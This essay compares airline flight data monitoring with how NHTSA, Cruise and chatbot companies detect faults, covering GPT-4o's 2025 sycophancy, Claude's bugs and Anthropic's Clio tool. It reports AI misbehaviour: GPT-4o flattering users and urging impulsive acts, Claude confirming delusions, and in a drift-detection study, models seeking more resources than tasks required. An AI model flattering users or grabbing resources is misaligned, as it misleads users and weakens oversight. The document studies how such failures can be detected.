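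Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars remotely to have a duty to find reportable crashes. The NTSB has recommended that new cars with Level 2 systems notify the manufacturer automatically. NHTSA replied to critics of its definition of "notice" that the term already covers information from any source. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that receives no information still has no duty to look for it.

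Duplicates distort the counts too. Two companies may report the same crash if they know different things about it, and NHTSA can't always match the reports when a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Here is how the three problems might combine for two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 50 | 20 |
| Separate crashes in those reports | 45 | 20 |
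| Share of its crashes the company hears about | All | Half |
| Actual crashes | 45 | 40 |
| Miles driven | 25 million | 4 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.8 | 10 |

Company A files two and a half times as many reports as Company B, but Company B's cars crash more than five times as often. A reader of the public data could find the first row directly and work out the second with some effort, but could not get the rest.

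The 2025 changes removed many minor crashes from the reports, so a fall in the count after June 2025 does not necessarily mean that the cars became safer.

### Duties closer to flight data monitoring

NHTSA's order would not count as flight data monitoring even if its numbers were perfect, because it covers only crashes and not ordinary trips. NHTSA has refused to add near misses to the order because reporting them would mean extra work for companies. Cruise did have such records, however. When NHTSA investigated the company, it identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which only five were collisions, according to the NHTSA document that closed the case. Under the order alone, NHTSA would have received only the reports of those five collisions.

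The settlement with Cruise went much further than the order. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage and number of vehicles by zip code, its significant software changes, and its known traffic violations, ticketed or not. It also had to disclose its safety metrics, the thresholds it had set for them, and the results that would require it to cut back its service. An airline safety manager would recognise most of that list. But GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months after the settlement, so the settlement did little to test this kind of reporting.

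Outside the US, UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since 2021 for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after the cars are on the road, use what they learn to correct problems, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. The car must record when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems also includes in-service monitoring and reporting. It was scheduled for a vote in June 2026, and UN vehicle rules take at least six months to come into force after a vote, so it could not apply before 2027.

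The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, compare that with a published set of safety principles, and report on it every year. Companies that withhold or falsify safety information commit a crime, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act would clearly have covered Cruise's written reports if the company had operated under it. But the Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

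California already collects some data on ordinary driving. Companies that carry paying passengers in driverless cars send the state's utilities commission quarterly figures on trips and miles. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which creates a record of violations that the company doesn't control. Rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025 go further, covering system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, the last of which is the closest to an airline exceedance.

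Federal rules may eventually move the same way. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with objective tests, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The rule's entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website also mentions metrics to track safety outcomes. Common metrics would fill the biggest gap in the present order only if companies also had to report the miles or encounters needed to calculate rates.

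### Who holds the data, and who needs protection

Robotaxi fleets meet the fifth condition, that one operator holds the data and can act on it. Cruise had the video within a day and could change the software on every car. Privately owned cars meet it much less well. Ford writes the BlueCruise software, but the owner drives the car and can stop sharing data with Ford without losing the feature.

Holding the data also gives a robotaxi company more control over how a crash is reported than an airline has. Aviation regulators don't receive the data from every flight either, but an airline's recorder mostly captures the work of pilots, and the pilots' gatekeeper also sees the evidence. In a driverless car, the company is in effect the driver. Cruise's cameras were independent enough of the driving software to show its mistake, but the account that regulators would read wasn't independent, because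 the company wrote it.

One remedy would be for companies to send NHTSA the video with every five-day report about an automated vehicle. NHTSA expects about 2,800 of those reports a year, or eight a day. If each video were as short as Cruise's, NHTSA would receive about six minutes of footage a day. Assessing the footage would take longer than watching it, and companies could still choose misleading clips, but the work would be manageable. NHTSA has rejected calls for independent verification of reports, saying it would delay them and add to the burden. Attaching a video the company already has should add little delay or burden.

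The sixth condition, that data are protected enough for people to cooperate, matters less when there is no pilot, because engineers can examine the software and replay the situation. But some people are still in much the same position as a pilot, including the remote agent who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals and the Cruise employees who knew about the dragging before their colleagues did.

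NHTSA's order offers these people little protection. The agency publishes most of each report and can use any of it to open a defect investigation. In the Cruise case, however, federal authorities penalized the company for what it left out of its reports, not for hitting the pedestrian. Airlines draw a similar line between honest mistakes and gross negligence. The UK Act comes closer to aviation practice by providing for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. US investigators at the NTSB already work this way, but they examine few crashes, and a company's daily monitoring has no equivalent of the gatekeeper.

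## Three chatbot faults that tests and routine checks missed

Waymo and Cruise knew which events to look for, since nobody disputes that a car should stop for a school bus. A chatbot's developer starts with a much vaguer idea of what a good answer is. In April 2025, OpenAI made its chatbot, ChatGPT, too flattering. Its competitor Anthropic made its Claude models perform worse in 2025 and again in 2026, and took weeks to confirm what users were already reporting. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies' own accounts, which are unusually frank but which outsiders can only partly check.

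### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

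The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can also favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

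OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results from its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and usage of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group liked the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, found that users were also more likely to return daily to this version, which staff called HH.

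OpenAI has experts try out each new model in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had not asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. The company relied on its favourable numbers despite a few people's unease.

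The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

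When an airline's crews start setting their flaps late, the late-flap rate goes up and someone investigates. OpenAI's satisfaction figures also went up, because users liked the model's sycophancy, but OpenAI took the rise as good news. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

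User ratings can mislead in the same way for other chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real Claude conversations, looked for exchanges in which a chatbot might distort someone's beliefs or take over their decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. When the risk was to a person's beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. The study also describes people who sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted sending it. A user who rates the draft when it appears can't yet take that regret into account.

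OpenAI could have measured sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. This was like an airline warning against hurried approaches in its manual without programming its flight data monitoring to detect when flaps are extended late.

### Claude's infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

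Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. In August 2025 the company introduced three bugs into the software and servers that run the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of them.

From 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. For more than three weeks it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread requests across servers, and reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Once one message had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to follow. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

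The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code.

The third bug also dates from late August. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing from the most likely. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find these tokens, and a hidden fault sometimes made it discard the most likely one. Whether this happened could depend on unrelated factors, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt might fail once and then work.

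Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to McAllister, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a model makes an error early in a program and corrects it later, a test that scores only the finished program will record a success. Users' reports were also confusing, because each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's change to the servers. An airline's analyst would have known the aircraft, date and runway for each event.

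The natural next step was to read some of the bad conversations, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can do this, particularly if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company admitting that the controls kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to find or reproduce the bugs.

An airline can hide a crew's names and still let the analyst see every parameter of the flight. Protecting privacy is much harder with a conversation, because the analyst needs the words a person typed as evidence, and those same words need protecting. Software can summarise large numbers of conversations without showing them to staff, but an engineer trying to reproduce a bug usually needs the exact prompt.

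Users provided much of the information that the tests and checks missed. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. The company found the causes only after numerous such reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In Claude Code, a model reads, edits and runs code for the user, often over many steps. Six months after the infrastructure bugs, Anthropic made three changes to the tool that overlapped in time and reduced its quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and causes.

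On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could change the setting back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

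Anthropic introduced the second change on 26 March to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

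The third change, made on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During its investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

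Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the reports apart from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff nor its evaluations could reproduce the problems.

Stella Laurenzo, who is outside Anthropic, found a pattern in ordinary use by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command). Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she reported closely fit the three causes it gives.

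This is the closest any of the three cases comes to measuring every flight. Nobody has to judge whether a session went well to count how often a model reads before it edits, and the count can shift before any single session has clearly failed. Anthropic has far more sessions than Laurenzo did, and a measure like this seems well worth tracking.

### How many trials it takes to see a small drop

Suppose a model completes 70% of its coding tasks and a change reduces this to 67%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which is the significance level. If each version attempts a separate set of tasks, the number needed per version is:

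n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the drop. The answer is about 3,750 independent trials per version. Because the drop is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many trials.

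Many test sets are much smaller. HumanEval, a well-known coding test, has 164 tasks (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 164 separate tasks per version, a developer could reliably detect only a fall of about 15 points or more. Even a large test may not reliably detect a small difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each 1.3 points or less, were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

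A developer can use far fewer trials by giving both versions the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, count only the questions where the result changes, because the others don't show which version is better. They then test whether the new version gets more of these questions wrong than right. If results change on about 10% of questions, which they consider typical when engineers optimise a model to run faster, the 3,750 trials fall to about 870. With this method they could attribute measured drops as small as 0.3% to real deterioration.

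So noise is a poor excuse for missing a three-point drop on a company's own test set. But the test set has to include the kind of task that got worse, and only Anthropic's broader set did. A drop is even harder to detect in live traffic, because a customer normally puts each question to only one version.

Trials may also be less independent than they look. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the true standard error was three times the usual estimate. A developer would need about nine times as many questions to compensate. Sticky routing creates a similar problem, since a single routing error can cause ten bad answers in one session.

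Things get much worse when a fault affects only a small part of the traffic. Suppose a fault halves the success rate, from 70% to 35%, on the requests it touches and leaves the rest alone. The 16% and 0.8% in this table are the shares from Claude's routing bug, and the success rates are invented:

| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | About 30 |
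| 16% | 64.4% | About 1,100 |
| 0.8% | 69.7% | About 420,000 |

A disastrous fault in 0.8% of requests is over a hundred times harder to detect from the average than a three-point drop across all requests. Averaging dilutes complaints in the same way. Suppose one session in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint, and a bug doubles that rate in the sessions it affects. If it affects every session, comparing 23,500 sessions with the bug to 23,500 without it would usually be enough to detect the increase. If it affects only one session in 20, perhaps because only those sit idle for an hour, each group would need about 6.4 million sessions.

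Airlines deal with this by sorting their data. Runway 09 at Bristol stood out once investigators separated it from the other runway, and 30 trials on the wrongly used servers would have exposed the invented fault. But an airline knows which runways it uses, whereas the group that matters for a chatbot might be one type of server or sessions left idle for an hour, and someone has to think of checking it. Checking every group isn't a complete answer, because 1,000 separate comparisons at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms.

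OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in 2025, so a large chatbot company could easily find 420,000 conversations. Getting a reliable verdict on each one would be much harder. A flight recorder measures the force of a landing directly, but a person or another system has to judge a chatbot's answer, and the easiest judgement to collect is the thumbs-up rating that misled OpenAI.

### Missing limits and hidden ones

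The first condition for flight data monitoring is that limits can be written in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic did not meet it, for different reasons.

OpenAI had a general statement that models shouldn't flatter people, but it had not specified sycophancy as something to measure. More data would not have helped, because none of the measures it used to approve the release would have counted flattery as a fault.

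For most of the Claude faults, the standard was clear enough. Code should work, and a model should keep track of why it is editing a file. The decline was too small, or confined to too few sessions, to stand out from normal variation. More data does help detect faults like these, as do paired questions and better sorting. The lower reasoning effort is an exception, because Anthropic had measured the loss but misjudged how much users would mind.

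The stray Thai and Chinese characters in English answers were almost as clear an exceedance as a flap out of position, and software can search for unexpected scripts without judging whether the answer is good. Anthropic has now added such a check to its deployment process, and could have done so earlier if anyone had thought of it.

### How quickly the companies fixed the faults

A defender of the companies could point out that they found and fixed all of these faults within days or weeks:

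| Fault | Days until the company began to fix it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 8 |
| Claude's best next token discarded | 10 to 18, depending on the model |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | 34 |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 |
| Claude Code's word limits | 4 |

This is fast compared with airlines, many of which compile monitoring results only monthly. A software company can also replace a faulty version everywhere within a day or so, while an airline has to retrain its pilots. This speed is a good defence against the Claude faults, which mostly wasted people's time and money.

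It is weaker for sycophancy. OpenAI removed HH after four days, but the version it restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had this problem. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That version remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model. The table also can't include any fault that nobody has found.

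### Staged rollouts, blocking tests and user reports

Both companies promised changes. Anthropic plans to release some updates gradually and to add "soak periods", in which it watches a change before going further. A gradual release limits the number of people a fault can reach. It also lets staff match complaints to a change, because they know who has which version. That would have helped a great deal when three changes overlapped.

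But OpenAI's A/B test was already a small first stage, and it gave the wrong result. For 24 days, Claude's routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, about as small a first stage as any company would plan, and Anthropic's evaluations still didn't detect it. Exposing fewer users to a fault limits the harm, but it also leaves less evidence of the fault. Anthropic has promised soak periods only for changes that might make the model less capable, so the deletion of old reasoning, which was meant to improve efficiency, might not have qualified.

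OpenAI's main remedy is to let behaviour tests block a release. It has added sycophancy to its tests and now formally treats problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons not to launch. It also promised to act on testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good. That promise may be more useful than the sycophancy test, because experienced testers can notice a fault that nobody has named yet, but it will also be harder to keep. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

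A behaviour test also needs careful design. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. The method first compares a model with itself to confirm that the result is close to zero, much as an engineer checks that an accelerometer reads 1.0 g in a parked aircraft. After this check, the method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. A single overall score would have missed the change because it was concentrated in certain behaviours, such as seeking more resources than a task required.

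One of Kaplan's models reasons before it answers, and its answers barely changed until 90% of the medical advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tests only the default setting, with reasoning on, could therefore approve a model that behaves worse for customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

Anthropic's remedy for its infrastructure bugs is to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. This monitoring would be closer to flight data monitoring than testing before release is. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, objected that Anthropic was relying on evaluations when it apparently lacked unit tests, which check whether a small piece of code gives the right output. He has a point about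 the discarded tokens, because comparing the approximate method with an exact one gives a yes-or-no answer without thousands of trials. The test would still have to include the configurations in which the bug appeared.

User reports did more than any planned check to reveal these faults. They resemble the reports that pilots file alongside the flight data, but pilots have training, a standard form and someone whose job is to reply. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. User reports also depend on someone watching the model's work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to a person working with the model but may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

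Under Anthropic's privacy rules, engineers can more easily read a conversation that a user has submitted as feedback, so a report can both alert them to a problem and provide evidence of it.

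## Clio and the analysis of whole populations of conversations

User reports cover only the faults that users notice and bother to describe. Airlines can find others by measuring every flight. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024. It uses Claude to sort large samples of conversations by subject, so that analysts can see what people do with the chatbot without reading the conversations.

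Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) say they built Clio because tests before release can only look for problems that someone has thought of, and because people send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio first extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For facets that require understanding the conversation, a small Claude model answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request?" in at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and all other proper nouns.

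Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k groups, where k can be many thousands. It puts each embedding in the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps the value of k secret because people running a coordinated scheme could use it to keep their activity too small to form its own group.

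A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from inside each group and the 50 nearest ones outside it, and uses them to name the group and describe what sets it apart. Claude then sorts the groups into broader categories over several levels. An analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down to something as narrow as help with writing a dark comedy. The analyst can also colour the map by another facet, such as language.

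Clio removes private details at several points. Claude leaves them out of the summaries and group descriptions, the software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude does a final check to remove any description that might still identify someone. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. An AI model also made these judgements, though it was right on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group small enough to discard.

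Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices. At that rate, a company with 100 million conversations a day could process them all for about $49,000 a day. The published studies use samples, but cost would not stop a large company from analyzing every conversation, as airlines do with their flights.

### How accurate the sorting is

Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations that covered several topics, where the summary omitted some topics. Staff also checked 5,904 group assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

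To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% expected from guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers attribute some of that drop to overlap between the subjects and some to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the invented conversations worse.

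In tests, Clio was good at identifying a conversation's topic, at least when there was only one, but the tests didn't measure the quality of Claude's answers. An airline's flight data shows how a crew flew, such as when they lowered the flaps, whereas Clio's basic output mainly shows what conversations were about.

### What a million conversations contained

The main study covered one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude's website from 17 to 24 October 2024. The largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter article about the same work, reports more than 7% for teaching and learning and nearly 6% for business strategy and operations. Thousands of small groups covered other topics, including dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry".

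The more useful results for safety came from a separate sample of 500,000 conversations. The researchers asked Claude to score how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They compared the average score for each group of conversations with the share flagged by Anthropic's existing classifiers, which are programs that detect possible violations of its rules. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the interesting groups were those where they disagreed.

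The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of one group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% of a group of unconstrained role-play conversations on sensitive themes. They also flagged plenty of harmless material, such as CVs full of personal information, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

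The researchers treated Claude's scores as the correct answers because they had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores on the 200 conversations that staff had read. That correlation is good but not perfect, so a disagreement between Claude and the classifier doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong. The false alarms are still convincing, because a CV clearly isn't an attempt to track somebody. Whether a piece of role play should have been flagged is more a matter of opinion.

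Clio also found abuse that was not visible in any single conversation. In September 2024, it grouped requests for search engine keywords on the same topic that came from many accounts. Each request was within the rules, but the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Measuring all flights can also reveal patterns that are not visible in any single flight.

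### Later studies of ChatGPT and Claude

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, tracks the chatbot's use from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers used AI classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, although OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the total as 1.5 million. Software removed personal details, and none of the researchers saw a user's message.

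People used ChatGPT mostly for everyday tasks, such as finding information and getting practical guidance, rather than for coding. Normal use of Claude is therefore a poor baseline for ChatGPT, even though the two products look much alike. As in Clio's main study, the categories describe what people wanted but not whether they got it.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations that may weaken users' judgement, comes closer to measuring how the chatbot behaves. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger one then graded the rest, from none to severe, for the risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Confirming a delusion, for example, counts as a severe risk to beliefs.

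| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

The averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

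Chance is a minor problem with a sample this size, since the count of 1,140 would typically vary by only about 3% between samples if nothing changed. Grading errors matter much more. If Claude wrongly put one in 2,000 harmless conversations into the severe category, those mistakes would account for 750 of the 1,140. Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that figure is too coarse to rule out such an error rate. The first filter also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the count. The researchers warn against reading the rates as precise.

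A steady error would matter less for spotting changes, which is what airlines mostly use such figures for. The researchers looked for a change in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025.

The researchers couldn't explain the rise. Anthropic had released new models at about that time, but the rise took months, which doesn't fit a sudden change in the software. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude, or a different set of people may have begun leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier subjects wasn't the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The invented airline could investigate its late flaps more easily, because it could split its figures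 by runway and then ask the crews.

### Finding odd flights without preset limits

Aviation can also manage without preset limits, so it may seem unfair to hold their absence against chatbots. According to MIT News, R. John Hansman of MIT argues that analysts who check only parameters chosen in advance may miss information that would make flying safer. His group developed a way to find unusual flights without defining in advance what counts as unusual.

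Li's 2013 thesis, *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, which Hansman supervised, describes how the software works. The software lines up all approaches by the moment of touchdown, then works backwards, reading every parameter at fixed distances from the runway. Each approach becomes a long list of numbers. In an early test the list had 6,279 entries, many of them nearly redundant because engine readings tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduced them to 95 while keeping 90% of the variation.

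Each landing approach is a point in a 95-dimensional space. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups of points and treats them as normal ways to land. Pilots review the outliers, which belong to no group.

Li tested the clustering method on 25,519 Airbus A320 approaches to one airport. Conventional exceedance detection had found a severe event in 729 of them. When the clustering method flagged the most unusual 10% of approaches, it caught 220 of the 729, or 30%. That is three times what a random 10% would catch, but the method would be a poor replacement for exceedance limits. A second version, which compares individual moments instead of whole approaches, caught 71%.

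The method is most useful for finding problems that exceedance limits miss. One flagged approach was unusually fast, with an unstable speed and a sharp drop in engine power, but exceedance detection had recorded only minor events. An expert who reviewed the flight thought the crew might have lost track of the aircraft's energy, and that a similar approach to a shorter runway could end in an overrun.

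Many outliers were harmless, however. One aircraft had switched to a parallel runway. In another test, four airline pilots reviewed 16 flagged flights, chosen to represent different patterns in a set of 10,528. All four considered some of the flights hazardous, including a fast approach with the engines idling until very late. They also agreed that others were fine. One flight stood out largely because the air pressure was high on a cold day, and one pilot praised the technique used in another flight as quiet and economical. The pilots disagreed about many of the flights, perhaps partly because each saw the data in a different layout.

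### Why an odd conversation says less about risk

So an outlier is only a lead in aviation too, but it is a useful one because approaches have so much in common. Every crew is trying to reach the same runway at a suitable speed, and each number in Li's list has a fixed meaning, such as the airspeed two miles before touchdown. Li assumes that most flights are safe, which is reasonable for airlines, so a flight whose numbers differ greatly from the rest has probably departed from a practice that works.

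The groups also make sense to an analyst. Li, Gariel and colleagues (2011) clustered take-offs by Boeing 777s and found three groups. One contained most of the take-offs, another matched a particular high-altitude airport, and the third matched take-offs at reduced power.

Conversations have no fixed point like touchdown by which to line them up, and even in aviation Li's whole-approach method works only for phases that have one. It also isn't obvious what to count as one conversation. Some people use ChatGPT in a single ongoing thread that jumps between topics, so "How People Use ChatGPT" classifies individual messages, with up to ten earlier ones as context.

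Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuous spread without well-separated clusters. K-means suits this because it assigns every conversation to a group, however badly the conversation fits. Clio therefore has no equivalent of the outliers that Li's method keeps for a pilot to review. In its ordinary form, Clio also discards the smallest groups to protect privacy.

A company that looked for outliers anyway would mostly find unusual subjects. Someone who wants a medieval recipe translated into Esperanto would be far from everyone else on the map but in no danger. Two people asking for advice about a break-up would be close together, even if the AI gave one of them sensible advice and told the other that her partner was spying on her.

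Common behaviour can also be the problem. In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users across ChatGPT. A method that uses the majority as its standard would have classed flattery as normal and might have flagged the occasional blunt reply.

This happens in aviation too. Exceedance detection found at least one minor event in 18,888 of Li's 25,519 approaches, or 74%, so most crews were slightly outside some limit. But the airline knows this because it has limits to compare its crews with. A chatbot company that relies on clustering alone has nothing to compare its model's habits with.

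A company can get closer to the flight method by grouping conversations according to how the chatbot behaved instead of what the user wanted. *Who's in Charge?* did this and found groups such as one in which Claude repeatedly confirmed that people were victims of organised stalking. But the researchers first had to define distorted beliefs and write a grading scale, which is still a limit set in advance, though a vaguer one than "landing flap by 500 ft".

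### What privacy costs in detail

The useful details of a conversation are often private, so Clio leaves some of them out to protect people. Its developers acknowledge that it may therefore miss some important groups of conversations, including discussions of certain public figures and organisations.

Minimum group sizes can also hide rare patterns. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample is one million, any pattern rarer than one in 20,000 conversations will usually be hidden or absorbed into a broader group. On a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, such a pattern could occur almost 5,000 times a day. A larger sample would contain more of these conversations, which would help the pattern reach the minimum.

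Anthropic's own safety investigations avoid much of this loss. They drop the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic can publish Clio's coarser results, but outsiders can't check the detailed ones from these investigations.

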